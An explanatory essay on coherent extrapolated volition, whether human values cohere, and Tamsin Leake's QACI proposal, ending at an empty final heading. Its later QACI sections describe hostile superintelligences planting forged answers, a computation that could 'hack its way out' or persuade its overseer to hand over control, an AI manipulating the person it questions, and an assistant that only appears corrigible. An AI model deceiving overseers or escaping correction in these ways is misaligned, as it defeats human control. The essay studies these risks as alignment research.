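# Tamsin Leake on coherent extrapolated volition and the coherence of human values

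## Coherent extrapolated volition and the objection that human values do not cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, so far as those wants agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He did not trust anyone, including himself, to write a finished list of moral principles for such an AI, so he looked for a way to refer the question back to humanity.

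Tamsin Leake disagrees with critics who have long argued that human wants are too inconsistent for coherent extrapolated volition to produce an answer. Leake, who writes as carado and published much of her early work on her blog carado.moe, co-founded the research group Orthogonal. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023) describes her plan for the group, which is to write a goal entirely in mathematics that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as its input. Her candidate goal, QACI, relies on a person's own deliberation to work out values. She had argued in 2022 that human values can be coherent enough for a project of this kind.

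### From a request to a volition

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision, but what Yudkowsky calls his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out what someone would want after improvements such as knowing more.

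The 2004 definition lists four of them. First, people know more, as with the boxes. Second, they think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if given another week. Third, they are more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but gives a principled reason. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Fourth, people have "grown up farther together", since nobody develops values in isolation and some of what makes people kinder is social.

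*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later article on Arbital, reduces the extrapolation of each person's volition to three directions: more true beliefs, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control. It includes all humans now alive, even small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. The dead and other animals get no direct say, though the living may decide on reflection to look after their interests. Yudkowsky also warns against giving this goal to the first powerful AI anyone builds. He says it suits developers who are already confident they can direct a superintelligence at a very complicated target.

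### What "coherent" means

Despite the name "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky has denied that he takes human volition to be coherent. In a remark reproduced in an Alignment Forum note, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that the word "coherent" refers to a limit on the AI, which "should only act on the coherent parts" of what extrapolation produces. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not make the choice itself.

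The 2004 paper uses three rough terms for how an extrapolation can go wrong. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Spread* is unpredictability, where the process might return different answers depending on chance or on things no one can compute. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement opposes them.

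Coherent extrapolated volition weighs how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. If 60 percent of humanity had a minor, muddled preference and 10 percent had a strong, clear one against it, the 10 percent might prevail. Yudkowsky would also have the AI act more readily to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves had an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons no present person could follow, he would have the AI stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes but not fill our lives with cheesecake. If muddle and spread grow too large overall, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down instead of guessing. He considered the details tentative, and by the end of the same paper he had doubts about building these rules into the first version at all.

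So the fact that people contradict themselves and each other does not refute CEV. Arbital's account of CEV assumes some disagreement. Nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. A critic has to argue that people would agree on nothing, or on too little to guide anything that matters. There are three quite different ways to argue this.

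### Conflict within one person

In decision theory, a *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something wanted because it serves another value. Pulling a child off a railway track is instrumental to the child's survival, which most people value terminally. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), an essay on what moral words refer to, Yudkowsky treats human morality as a large bundle of terminal values (happiness, survival, justice, individuality and many more) with no single value underlying them all. More knowledge can resolve a conflict between instrumental values, since it may show that one of them doesn't serve its purpose. It helps less when someone wants both freedom and security for their own sake and cannot fully have both.

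A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. Coherence within a person means that the person's wants rank outcomes in this way without contradiction. People's wants often don't. Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Behavioural economists have produced circular preferences like these in many experiments. A utility function for the diner would need u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. He would pay a cent to trade mushroom for pineapple, another to trade pineapple for onion, and a third to trade onion for mushroom, ending with the slice he started with.

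The objection applies to individuals as well as groups. A comment in the discussion *The ever expanding moral circle* suggests treating a single unitary agent as the case where coherence is trivial, but the objection is that people are not unitary. Fred's hatred and his principles are both his. To say that his principles should override his hatred, the extrapolator needs a view about which part of Fred has authority over the rest, and the list of improvements doesn't include one. Arbital concedes that greater self-control raises this question. If Fred is divided over which part should have authority, then "what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished to be" may have no definite meaning.

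Yudkowsky's proposal never required people to have utility functions. "Human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", he wrote in 2004, while arguing that ten commandments would miss most of our hundreds of drives. Arbital answers the pizza case by asking how a decent friend would help. The friend could let the diner choose from all three slices at once, work out which one he would enjoy most, or explain circular preferences to him and ask again. If his answer then depended on how the friend explained it, the friend could use one of the other methods, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It would be absurd to refuse to help because the diner has no utility function.

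The reply works for pizza, and it shows that help does not require a complete ranking. But the friend's methods can pick different slices, which is harmless only because the choice matters so little. When the options are whole futures and terminal values conflict, most of the help still possible may be avoiding outcomes as clearly bad as a poisoned slice.

### Conflict between people that survives reflection

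Coherence between people means that their extrapolated wants agree, or at least combine without contradiction. Yudkowsky hopes for it because humans share a psychology. If three people find a pie and argue over how to divide it, all of them will think of taking a third each. He admits that a psychopath might want the whole pie and never change their mind. He is hopeful but not certain about everyone else. After a million years of thought and with all the facts, two people might be much closer to agreement than they are now, or they might not.

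A LessWrong post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that the hope for coherence rests on the wrong sample of human behaviour. It compares a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian (who wants the greatest sum of well-being), a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Knowing their ideologies is almost no help in predicting whether they are rude or kind to the people around them, but it is more help in predicting how they would vote or give to charity. Ideology is the best predictor of what each would do with complete power over the universe, and one person's paradise would be close to hell for the rest. CEV moves everybody toward this last case. The post concludes, "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", and proposes finding the shared volition first and extrapolating afterwards.

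The objection's weak point is that these paradises are what people want before any extrapolation. One reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, says that the AI would tell a believer what it expects to follow from each choice, rather than record the believer's reaction to slogans, so grand ideals would count mainly where they affect concrete, lived-in situations. Asked whether that had always been the plan, the writer said he had not formulated the issue explicitly at the time. Another commenter expects agreement to get easier with reflection, because people can compromise on a joint goal and cooperation has grown over history. A third makes the opposite point by parodying an argument every camp can make, that people who reject its ideology do so only because they were badly brought up or haven't done the maths, and so will naturally get over it in the CEV.

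One version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone being ignorant. A commenter on Arbital's article grants that a richer world could satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world, and realising any of these takes resources that someone else would use differently. Neither growth nor perfect information removes that conflict. CEV can offer compromise, or inaction on the disputed points. Both are workable, but a compromise needs a rule for weighing people against each other, and their agreement doesn't supply one.

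### Reflection that depends on the path

Both objections so far assume that there is a fact about what each person would want on reflection. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, a reader called Marcello doubted this. Yudkowsky had described our present values as an approximation to the morality we would have after hearing all the arguments. Marcello saw no reason why that morality should be coherent even for one person: "It's god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic." God-shatter is Yudkowsky's own image for human wants, which he sees as the many fragments that natural selection left in us. Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and what follows from them doesn't depend on the order in which you prove the theorems.

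Marcello argued that a person is not like that, because the order in which you hear the arguments, or your mood when you hear them, could decide which ones you come to trust. Parts of the brain sometimes compete to settle a moral dilemma, and the outcome may depend on whether you have just had a cup of coffee. This is path dependence, in which small differences along the way lead reflection to different values. Removing such accidents from the process would itself take many moral judgments. He ended by asking what happens if there is more than one basin of attraction, meaning more than one set of values toward which reflection can settle and then stay, or if there are none.

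The reply in the thread was again to build the AI so that it acts only where coherence exists. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of CEV, asked why anyone should expect coherence in the first place, since very few possible computations give the same result whatever the order of their inputs, and human moral judgment seems sensitive to order. His test was to imagine a hostile superintelligence that wants to persuade you of some morality and then have you ignore every later argument. If it could do this to you, and to someone else with a different morality, then the values each of you ends up with depend as much on the persuader as on you.

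He then argued that even if most orderings of the arguments lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion could be accidental and, by our current values, horrifying, because nothing shaped human minds to hear all possible moral arguments. Convergence would then give us no reason to want the AI's answer. Another commenter noted that we have only imagined short chains of moral reasoning, perhaps under a thousand steps, and that these may be a poor guide to long ones. Someone else asked whether "not acting" means anything for an AI that controls the whole world.

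Roughly a decade later, a commenter returned to Marcello's question and conceded most of the objection behind it. He imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living comfortably together and debating what the AI should do until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. He granted that slightly different versions of this set-up might well lead the AI to different answers, but he would still be content with one chosen at random, since an answer can be far better than paperclips even if it is one of many. In 2004, Yudkowsky had been nearly as untroubled by the possibility of several self-consistent endpoints, provided that we end up somewhere nice to live.

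I think this is the right reply to the worry about many basins, though it means CEV promises only a good outcome, rather than the single outcome determined by humanity's values. It also assumes that the basins are mostly good, which Wei Dai questioned. The commenter had no answer to Marcello's other possibility, that most versions would go on deferring and delegating forever, and wrote that this would be a bad situation indeed.

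According to the Arbital article, a total failure to cohere would suggest that the designers had picked a silly way to construe volition and should rethink it. But the article also cautions that after a dozen failed definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The dispute continues. In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley, who had written two years earlier about the problem that changeable human values pose for CEV, published a proposal to ground value learning in evolutionary psychology as an alternative to CEV. In January 2026 *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2. What Values May an AI Learn*, by the pseudonymous Towards Keeperhood, included a section on CEV, and commenters argued about it. One reader wanted every mention of CEV to note that its creator "almost immediately disavowed it". Another denied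 this and said that many people would defend the idea, mostly as a shared reference point for distributing the gains from AI fairly and for what success would look like.

The first reader withdrew the word "disavowed". The mix-up goes back to the 2004 paper, in which Yudkowsky calls his own essay "already obsolete". He was correcting a confusion there between two uses of CEV, as a first procedure for asking people what they want and as a description of the world they would then live in, and he kept the first use. The reader still objected that extrapolating people in different directions, or idealising them in different ways, gives different answers. But the reader thought this objection hardly worth settling now, because he did not expect developers to aim their first powerful systems at human values at all. A third participant wondered whether CEV had drifted over the years from a specific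 plan into a very indirect pointer.

Leake wants to give an AI a mathematical goal. Unlike a pointer, which can allow several answers, such a goal has to specify which extrapolation is meant.

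## Leake's case that values are coherent enough

A mathematical goal can specify one extrapolation only if there is something definite to extrapolate. Leake defended this possibility in her 2022 post "CEV can be coherent enough". What follows draws on her later comments about CEV and terminal values, not on the text of that post. Together they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The terminal values a person endorses are ones that should stay fixed. What properly changes over a life is instrumental.
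2. With unlimited time, a suitable person can work out what their terminal values are and protect them while doing so.
3. If that person wants everybody's values satisfied, an AI that satisfies the person's values will satisfy everybody's, and people don't have to agree beforehand.
4. Getting any good future at all is worth far more than getting exactly the right one, so some leftover vagueness costs little.

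None of this requires people to be coherent today.

### Fixed values under changing ones

Leake made the claim about fixed values in a comment on a series of posts about value change. The series argued that human values are malleable, and that stopping people from changing them in legitimate ways can do real harm. Leake disagreed with the premise. She says that terminal values, which she also calls axiomatic or intrinsic, are the ones we don't want to change or lose over time, and that the changes described in the series are changes in instrumental values.

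On politics, for example, Leake agrees that our preferences about how to organise society should change over time, but takes this to mean only that they aren't terminal. In her view, our terminal values on the subject are "meta-values", which concern how the other values should change and should themselves stay as they are. The series argues for protecting people's freedom to revise what they care about, and Leake can count that freedom among the meta-values, so her position is closer to that of the series than it sounds.

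As a description of people, though, the claim is too easy to satisfy, because it would fit any life. Suppose someone wants v₁ at twenty, v₂ at forty and v₃ at sixty. The rule "want v₁ at twenty, v₂ at forty and v₃ at sixty" never changes, so we could call the rule terminal and everything else instrumental. Leake avoids the problem by talking about *endorsed* values, which means the person has to accept the rule as what they really care about. Hardly anyone would accept this one.

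One harder case is a man who never cared about children, has a daughter, and comes to love her for her own sake. Leake could say that he always had a fixed value, such as caring for whoever becomes close to him. He might say instead that he gained a new terminal value and is glad of it, and it's not obvious why her description is better than his. Her description also has a drawback, because a value has to be more general to stay fixed through more changes, and "care for whoever becomes close to you" gives an AI much less guidance than "protect this girl".

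In the same comment, Leake concedes that people aren't coherent enough as agents to have immutable terminal values. Their values drift, they are confused about them, and they don't distinguish well between terminal and instrumental ones. She concludes that we should figure out our axiomatic values and keep those from changing. Alignment would then have to get only those values right, because everything else is instrumental to them. So she expects people to reach coherence by reflecting, and her argument depends on how well that reflection goes.

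### Fixed values can still conflict

Sorting values into terminal and instrumental can settle conflicts between instrumental values, but not between two terminal ones. Values can also contradict each other without ever changing. The diner with circular tastes in pizza, for example, could keep them all his life. Someone whose values changed every year could still have a consistent ranking each year. Leake's claim responds to worries about drift, which are separate from the objection that one person's values can conflict.

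Suppose a woman scores one future at 9 for freedom and 3 for security, and another at 4 for freedom and 7 for security. She gives freedom a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives security the remaining 1 − w. The freer future then totals 3 + 6w and the safer one 7 − 3w, so the freer one wins only if w is above 4/9. Every choice of w produces a coherent ranking, so wanting to be coherent won't tell her which w to use. A commenter in the discussion *coherent extrapolated dreaming* asked about this problem in general: aren't there usually at least two coherent paths out of an incoherence, and does CEV pick one?

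Leake's best support here is the time CEV would give people to deliberate. She describes CEV as a way to have "infinite time to solve the necessary problems", which she thinks people won't otherwise get, because AI will soon kill them or destructive competition will wear them down. QACI is meant to provide that time. With enough of it, the woman weighing freedom against security will probably find a w she can live with. But the conflict within her will then have become one of path dependence, because she might have settled on a different w if she had thought about things in another order.

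### Holding on to the starting values

Leake also has an answer to path dependence, though she gave it in reply to the narrower worry that power corrupts idealists. She argues that people who are changing for the worse in ordinary life have few ways to go back, but someone inside CEV could use the process to design better versions of it, each more likely to "retain/recover" the values they held just before CEV began. Leake grants that many people would mess this up. She thinks it is enough to find one person or group who would do all right, and that a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute plausibly would. Choosing the AI's goal is then largely a matter of finding someone smart and reasonable with good "goal-content integrity", meaning that their final goals stay the same over time.

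This gives Leake a standard for judging Marcello's many possible endpoints. An endpoint is bad if it has lost the values the person started with. The standard counts against Wei Dai's hostile persuader, because hardly anyone wants an enemy to choose their morality. But it can't be more precise than the starting values, and Leake says people are confused about those. If the woman had no definite w at the start, endpoints at 0.3 and 0.6 may be equally faithful to her.

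She also has to learn things during her reflection, and some of them should change her mind. To protect her starting values, she has to tell whether a change of mind comes from a discovery or from a corruption of those values, and either can feel like finally seeing the truth.

### The devout churchgoer

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in 2024, in the comments under *all we need is a pointer*, a LessWrong post since retitled *The formal goal is a pointer*. The post defends plans like QACI against the complaint that no one could compute them. It argues that developers need a goal that points firmly at human values but don't need to know those values themselves, and that a superintelligence will work out the rest.

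Wei Dai asked whether people who had done great damage, such as Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lacked a pointer to the right values or had one and made mistakes. The post's writer was 60 percent confident that both men, and just about everyone else, would converge to nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had good enough decision theory. The writer would even be "pretty comfortable" with maximising Bankman-Fried's CEV. Wei Dai wasn't comfortable with maximising his own, partly because power might change what he valued.

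The writer then asked Wei Dai what he thought of one of Leake's posts. He replied that "someone could definitely be wrong about what they want", and described a person who thinks being faithful to God is really important. This person attends church each week so that their faith doesn't weaken, and would also rely on a religious, superintelligent AI assistant for this if one were available.

The churchgoer may be wrong only about the facts. If he wants to be faithful because he believes that God exists and deserves it, then his churchgoing is instrumental, and in Leake's terms he would give it up if he learned that the belief was false. But he may want faithfulness for its own sake, and then it's less clear what his mistake would be. Wei Dai acknowledges this by saying that the sentence about being wrong has no meaning if normative anti-realism is true, which is the view that there are no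 facts about what anyone ought to value.

The assistant makes the example harder for Leake, because the churchgoer would use it to hold on to the values he started with, just as her ideal deliberator uses the process. He might have excellent goal-content integrity. An outsider who thinks God doesn't exist will say that the churchgoer is protecting an error, but he would see himself as protecting what matters most.

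I think Leake's best answer is to start by agreeing that people can be wrong about what they want. She has already said that they confuse terminal and instrumental values. She can then ask the churchgoer whether he wants to be faithful to God or only to go on feeling faithful. Most believers would say the first, and would think it a terrible waste to devote themselves to something that doesn't exist. If he agrees, his own values give him a reason to find out whether God exists, and an assistant that keeps the evidence from him is working against those values. If he would rather stay faithful whether or not God exists, then he isn't mistaken by his own standards. His critics have different values, and they should choose someone else to do the deliberating.

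It's a good answer to what counts as a mistake, but correcting his mistake may not leave the churchgoer with a definite set of values. In the discussion *which values are stable under ontology*, one participant argues that real values survive a change in beliefs about what exists. When people learned that a person is a collection of atoms, they kept valuing each other and redefined what they valued in the new terms. The participant suggests that values might even be *defined* as whatever survives such changes, a move much like Leake's. Another disagrees, and mentions religious people, who think God has a unique metaphysical status. If the churchgoer stops believing, his faithfulness might turn into loyalty to his congregation, or a love of honesty, or nothing. Several of these could seem to him like what he had wanted all along.

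Her answer also doesn't require him to look for the truth. Yudkowsky's extrapolation gives people true beliefs whether or not they ask for them, while someone in charge of his own deliberation can decide not to check his beliefs. In Wei Dai's other example, which doesn't involve religion, a person might be overconfident about their philosophical abilities and skip precautions that matter when the stakes are high. The same thread may contain a mild case of this. The post's writer is "pretty confident" that their own values satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which someone's choices between gambles fit a utility function, and concludes that moral theories incompatible with this are almost definitely wrong. The writer may be right, but if not, unlimited time helps only if they reopen the question.

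Leake points out that the deliberator doesn't have to solve morality alone. He can defer to other people inside the process, or design a better scheme and defer to that. This would help someone who knows he might be wrong, but the churchgoer and the overconfident philosopher don't think they need it.

### Moving the disagreement into one head

Leake answers the objection that people will still disagree after reflection by saying that they don't have to agree first. Her mathematical versions of CEV work only for one person or a small group, which she considers fine as long as that person or group wants all of humanity to have its values satisfied. Satisfying humanity's values is then "merely the outcome" of satisfying their own.

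This gives the AI a single source of values, which helps anyone trying to write a goal in mathematics, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. A deliberator who wants both the fundamentalist and the libertarian to get what they value must decide how much each gets when they can't both have everything. Their disagreement becomes a conflict among the deliberator's own aims, which the deliberator must weigh against each other, as with freedom and security.

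How serious the conflict is depends on what people's values are about. In another comment, Leake accepts a distinction between values about what the entire cosmos should be like and values about the kind of places one wants to live in, and suggests calling them "global" and "personal". Her example of a personal value is which servers a person would want to spend time on in a utopia of uploaded minds. The commenter on Arbital's article made much the same distinction, saying that a richer world can satisfy most personal values together, but not global ones that conflict. Leake's reply is strongest if most of what people want is personal, but nobody knows whether it is.

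### How much coherence is enough

Leake can accept some of these gaps if they do little harm. *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse*, a post that appears to be hers, argues that the "vast majority of the utility you have to gain" comes from getting a utopia instead of everyone dying forever, and that making sure it is the right utopia matters far less. A commenter answered that one person's utopia may be worse than death to somebody else, and doubted that CEV exists at all.

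An example, which isn't Leake's, shows why the difference between them matters. Ann, Ben and Cal have finished reflecting, and each has a perfectly coherent ranking of four futures: three different utopias (A, B and C) and extinction (X).

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C | X |
| Ben | B | C | A | X |
| Cal | C | A | B | X |

Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Each preference wins by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a circle, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. All three people put X last, so the group still unanimously rejects extinction. If Ann, Ben and Cal are three drives in one person and the majority of drives wins, that person has circular preferences like the diner's but still firmly rejects X.

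This is a good example of values that are coherent enough. Suppose each member of the group values their favourite at 10, the next at 9, the third at 8 and extinction at 0. If an AI picked among A, B and C at random, everyone would get an outcome they value at 8 or more, which is far better than extinction. The group's values can therefore guide an AI, even though a critic would be right that they don't produce a coherent ranking of A, B and C.

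The group's choice among the utopias depends on the order of voting. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which utopia wins, so the result can be path-dependent even when every person's values are fixed.

A small change in the rankings would also break the unanimous verdict against extinction (X). If each person moves X up one place, so that they would rather die than live in their least favourite utopia, Ann objects to C, Ben to A and Cal to B. Each utopia still beats extinction by two votes to one, but none beats it unanimously. This is a small example of the commenter's worry. An equal lottery over A, B and C might restore agreement. If extinction is still worth 0 and the least favourite utopia is worth −c, each person values the lottery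 at (10 + 9 − c)/3, which is better than extinction as long as c is below 19. The three can therefore still agree unless they find their least favourite utopias extremely bad.

An AI built to maximise a mathematical goal would need numbers for all four futures. Leake says that if some actions are preferable to others, the person in QACI can express which ones they want in a "fully lossless" way with a utility function. In the original table, that person could give A, B and C a value of 1 and X a value of 0. This records the unanimous verdict, though no set of numbers could record the circle. The AI would avoid extinction and then bring about whichever utopia it could achieve most reliably, even if the chance of success was only one in a million higher and none of the three cared about the difference.

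Leake also mentions the option of returning a utility function that favours building an assistant that people can correct and that would help them devise a better scheme. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to keep acceptable options open. It would give Ann, Ben and Cal more time, but they would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when the assistant asked them to choose.

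## How QACI replaces extrapolation with deliberation

Leake's argument relies mostly on a person thinking for a very long time. QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, is her attempt to give somebody that time and turn their conclusion into a goal for an AI. It defines the goal by what the person would have answered if they had received a different question. Leake describes it as "an implementation of CEV".

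Leake wants the whole definition written in mathematics, because a superintelligence given an informal description of somebody's values could pick whichever interpretation made its job easiest. She says fully formal definitions are the only ones she knows of that keep their meaning regardless of what kind of AI reads them.

### One week, repeated

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random data, called the question, and a person opens it. If the file had instead contained the words "return a good scoring of actions", the person would have thought about the request for about a week and saved an answer in a second file. The AI's goal depends on that answer, even though nobody writes it in the real world.

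An AI that asked a living person its questions could manipulate them into giving a convenient answer. In QACI the week is over before the AI starts running, and the AI doesn't write the question.

Leake uses the two files as landmarks to refer to the answer in pure mathematics. The AI treats each possible universe as a program, gives simpler ones more weight, and looks for the question file inside them. Leake worked out the details with Julia Persson at Orthogonal. Their method searches for pairs of functions. One splits a state of the world into the file b and everything else, τ, and the other combines τ with a different file, b′. Running the altered world forward leads to the answer, which carries a long cryptographic signature so that the AI can recognise it. The method favours simple, fast functions and the earliest matching answer, since a later one is more likely to be another AI's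 forgery.

A week is far too short to decide what a superintelligence should do. So the answer can be a mathematical expression that calls QACI again with a new question, such as the person's notes from the first week. The same person then opens those notes on the same morning, works for another week, and can pass on better notes:

q₀ → q₁ → q₂ → … → qₙ → u

Here q₀ is the original request, each later q is a file of notes, each arrow is one week, and u is the final answer. Nobody sets n in advance. A thousand rounds would be about nineteen years of thought by someone who never ages more than a week. Leake compares this to sending messages to your past self at one fixed moment, and thinks you could have explained the core idea to someone living before the industrial revolution.

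The person can also call several rounds at once, in case one goes wrong. In Leake's example, a truck hits the person during the week. If one round in a hundred failed for a reason like this, a single chain of 1,000 rounds would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of surviving, or about 0.00004. If three independent copies of the person did each round, and any one of them could carry on the work, the chance would rise to (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. But copies give little protection against a mistake that all three make because they are the same person.

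The rounds also have to end. The AI would have no answer to find if someone replied "the opposite of whatever I would answer to this question" or always asked for another week. Neither QACI nor the commenter who imagined a thousand Paul Christianos has a remedy for endless deferral. QACI's arithmetic might even make the outcome worse. For each hypothesis about where the question is, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of all the valid answers so they total 1. If the person's real answer had a weight of 0.0099, and some stray data that happened to look like an answer had 0.0001, the real answer would get 99 percent of the influence. If the person never finished, the stray data would get all of it.

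### What the final answer contains

The final answer u is a function that gives each available action a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the AI outputs one action, such as a computer command, and then stops. Leake expects a powerful AI to use this action to build and launch a better AI.

Scoring actions is easier for the person than describing a good world in mathematics. They could even define u(a) as the number they would give after a further deliberation about action a, so they would not need a formula for goodness.

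No AI could compute all this exactly, but Leake thinks reasonable guesses will do. One example comes from her dialogue explaining QACI, whose speakers are characters from the anime *Evangelion*. You can guess that Shinji, a character in the show, is more likely to be thinking about his dad than about the pope's uncle, without simulating the history of the universe up to that moment.

Leake suggested building a corrigible assistant, one that people can correct, when a commenter asked what happens if nothing ought to be maximised. Actions that lead to such an assistant could score 1 and everything else 0. The AI would still maximise u, but what it built wouldn't have to maximise anything. The commenter also worried that the right function might be too big to write down. Leake thinks an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) is probably enough to describe a communication channel between an AI and a human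 on Earth, and therefore enough to have an assistant ask people what they want. The person would still have to define the assistant precisely, because if the definition had a gap, an assistant that only appeared to accept correction could also score 1.

### What happens to the coherence problem

QACI builds in none of the improvements that Arbital lists for CEV. The person gets time and decides what to learn, whom to consult, and how to settle conflicts.

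This helps with Fred, whose hatred of Steve conflicts with his principles. Designers can let him decide which should take priority, but that doesn't guarantee he will hate Steve less. Each round starts with the same Fred on the same morning, as angry at Steve as ever, and he can learn only from his notes that he argued himself out of the murder a week ago.

The restart also has an advantage, because years of power or isolation can't change his character. His notes are the main thing that could mislead him. A character in Leake's dialogue worries about "weird memetic selection effects", in which an idea might survive from one set of notes to the next because it is catchy, whether or not it is right.

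The format of the answer also rules out contradictions. The diner can't express his circular tastes as a function, so he has to give up one of his preferences or declare a tie. If he finishes at all, the AI gets a coherent ranking. But he could have produced one by tossing a coin, so the ranking's authority has to come from his endorsing how he reached it, not from its coherence.

An earlier version of the mathematics, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, includes a partial check on this. Someone might not know how to put a meaningful number on an action, so the AI could ask which of two actions is better. It would present each pair in both orders and treat a preference that stayed the same as a real signal. This would detect some effects of order, the smallest kind of path dependence. It wouldn't detect the problem with the diner, who prefers onion to pineapple whichever comes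 first and is just as firm about the other two pairs.

The sketch also leaves other hard questions to the person, including which decision theory, or rules for choosing under uncertainty, the AI should use. Leake's view of CEV as a source of time matters most here. Leake points out that nobody else makes progress between rounds of the deliberation, because every round goes back to the same week.

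The woman who couldn't decide how to weigh freedom against security could use that time to start fifty chains of rounds, each with a different prompt, and have a later round compare the results. If the results agreed, she would have some evidence that the order of the arguments hardly matters, and if they didn't, she would at least know that she had a choice to make.

The person deliberating has unlimited time in total, but each round lasts only a week. During that week the rest of the world carries on, and somebody might launch an unaligned superintelligence. Leake lists this among the problems she has not solved, and it is a reason to keep each round short.

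### When the AI is unsure of the answer

The AI will never be certain what the person would have answered. It could take the likeliest hypothesis about the person and maximise the function that this version of them would return. Leake rejects this and has the AI average over all the hypotheses. If P(M) is the probability of hypothesis M, and U(M, a) is the score that action a gets under it, the AI chooses the action with the highest total of P(M) × U(M, a). An example with three hypotheses and two actions shows the difference:

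| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Action a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Action b | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

An AI that used only the most likely hypothesis would choose a, even though a has a 60 percent chance of being worthless by the person's own judgment. Averaged across the hypotheses, b scores 0.86 and a scores 0.4.

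Averaging may also reduce path dependence, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not Leake's claim. Suppose the three hypotheses differ only in the person's mood on the first morning, and each mood leads to a different moral conclusion. The AI would then choose b, which all three versions of the person rate at 0.8 or more. But if it learned that the first mood was the real one, it would go back to a. Some variation between the versions might remain even with perfect knowledge, because Leake and Persson model a quantum universe, where the same week can turn out differently in different branches.

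Averaging also rewards extreme scores. For example, two versions of the person might be equally likely. One scores action a at 1 and action b at 0, while the other mildly prefers b, scoring it 0.55 and a 0.45. Action a wins by 0.725 to 0.275, mostly because the first version's scores are further apart. Leake suggests exploring a remedy in which every scoring function gets a limited supply of votes to spread over the actions.

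A commenter suggested that some hypotheses might be malign, for instance because a hostile superintelligence has planted forged answers for the AI to find. If these hypotheses have a total probability of 5 percent, averaging gives them some influence over every decision. The commenter proposed drawing one hypothesis at random and following it, which would be safe 95 percent of the time.

The other 5 percent of the time, a malign hypothesis would have complete control. With averaging and scores capped at 1, a catastrophe that every honest hypothesis scores at 0 can't average more than 0.05. Malign hypotheses could still decide close contests. If the honest ones score two actions at 0.90 and 0.87, and the malign ones score them at 0 and 1, the second wins by 0.8765 to 0.855. Averaging looks safer as long as the honest hypotheses give dangerous actions much lower scores. Leake and Persson also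 consider replacing averaging with a bargaining method called Rose, to make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another.

Leake did some work on QACI2, a simpler successor, but considers it superseded by ESP, the epistemic state prior. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* explains that ESP keeps the repeated rounds of deliberation and would model the person through their beliefs, in the hope of giving malign hypotheses less weight.

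### Dangerous computations inside the deliberation

Because answers are mathematical expressions, the person can write one that would take enormous computation to evaluate, and read the result in the next round. Adele Lopez asked what stops such a computation from becoming an optimiser that tries to "hack its way out" into the real QACI. For example, the woman weighing freedom against security might ask for the most convincing argument on the subject among all texts of a certain length, and that text might persuade her to hand over control.

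In *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, Leake answers that nothing fundamentally prevents this, and that the person has to be careful about what they run. Lopez replies that this sounds like a big part of what it would mean to have solved alignment. Leake then suggests that, to be careful, the person could avoid using the tool entirely, or wait until they have proofs that any large computation they run is safe or until they have very slowly built a corrigible AI.

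Lopez is right that QACI leaves this problem for the person to solve. They have a better chance than a real laboratory, since they have no competitors and can spend a thousand years on the proofs before they run anything. But they have to be careful in every round, and the extra copies that protect against trucks create more chances to make a mistake. If each copy had a 1 in 100,000 chance per round of running something dangerous, three copies would have about a 3 percent chance over 1,000 rounds. Never using the tool is the safest option, and its drawback is mostly that the work would take longer, which matters little because QACI allows plenty of time.

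### Whether time makes anyone wiser

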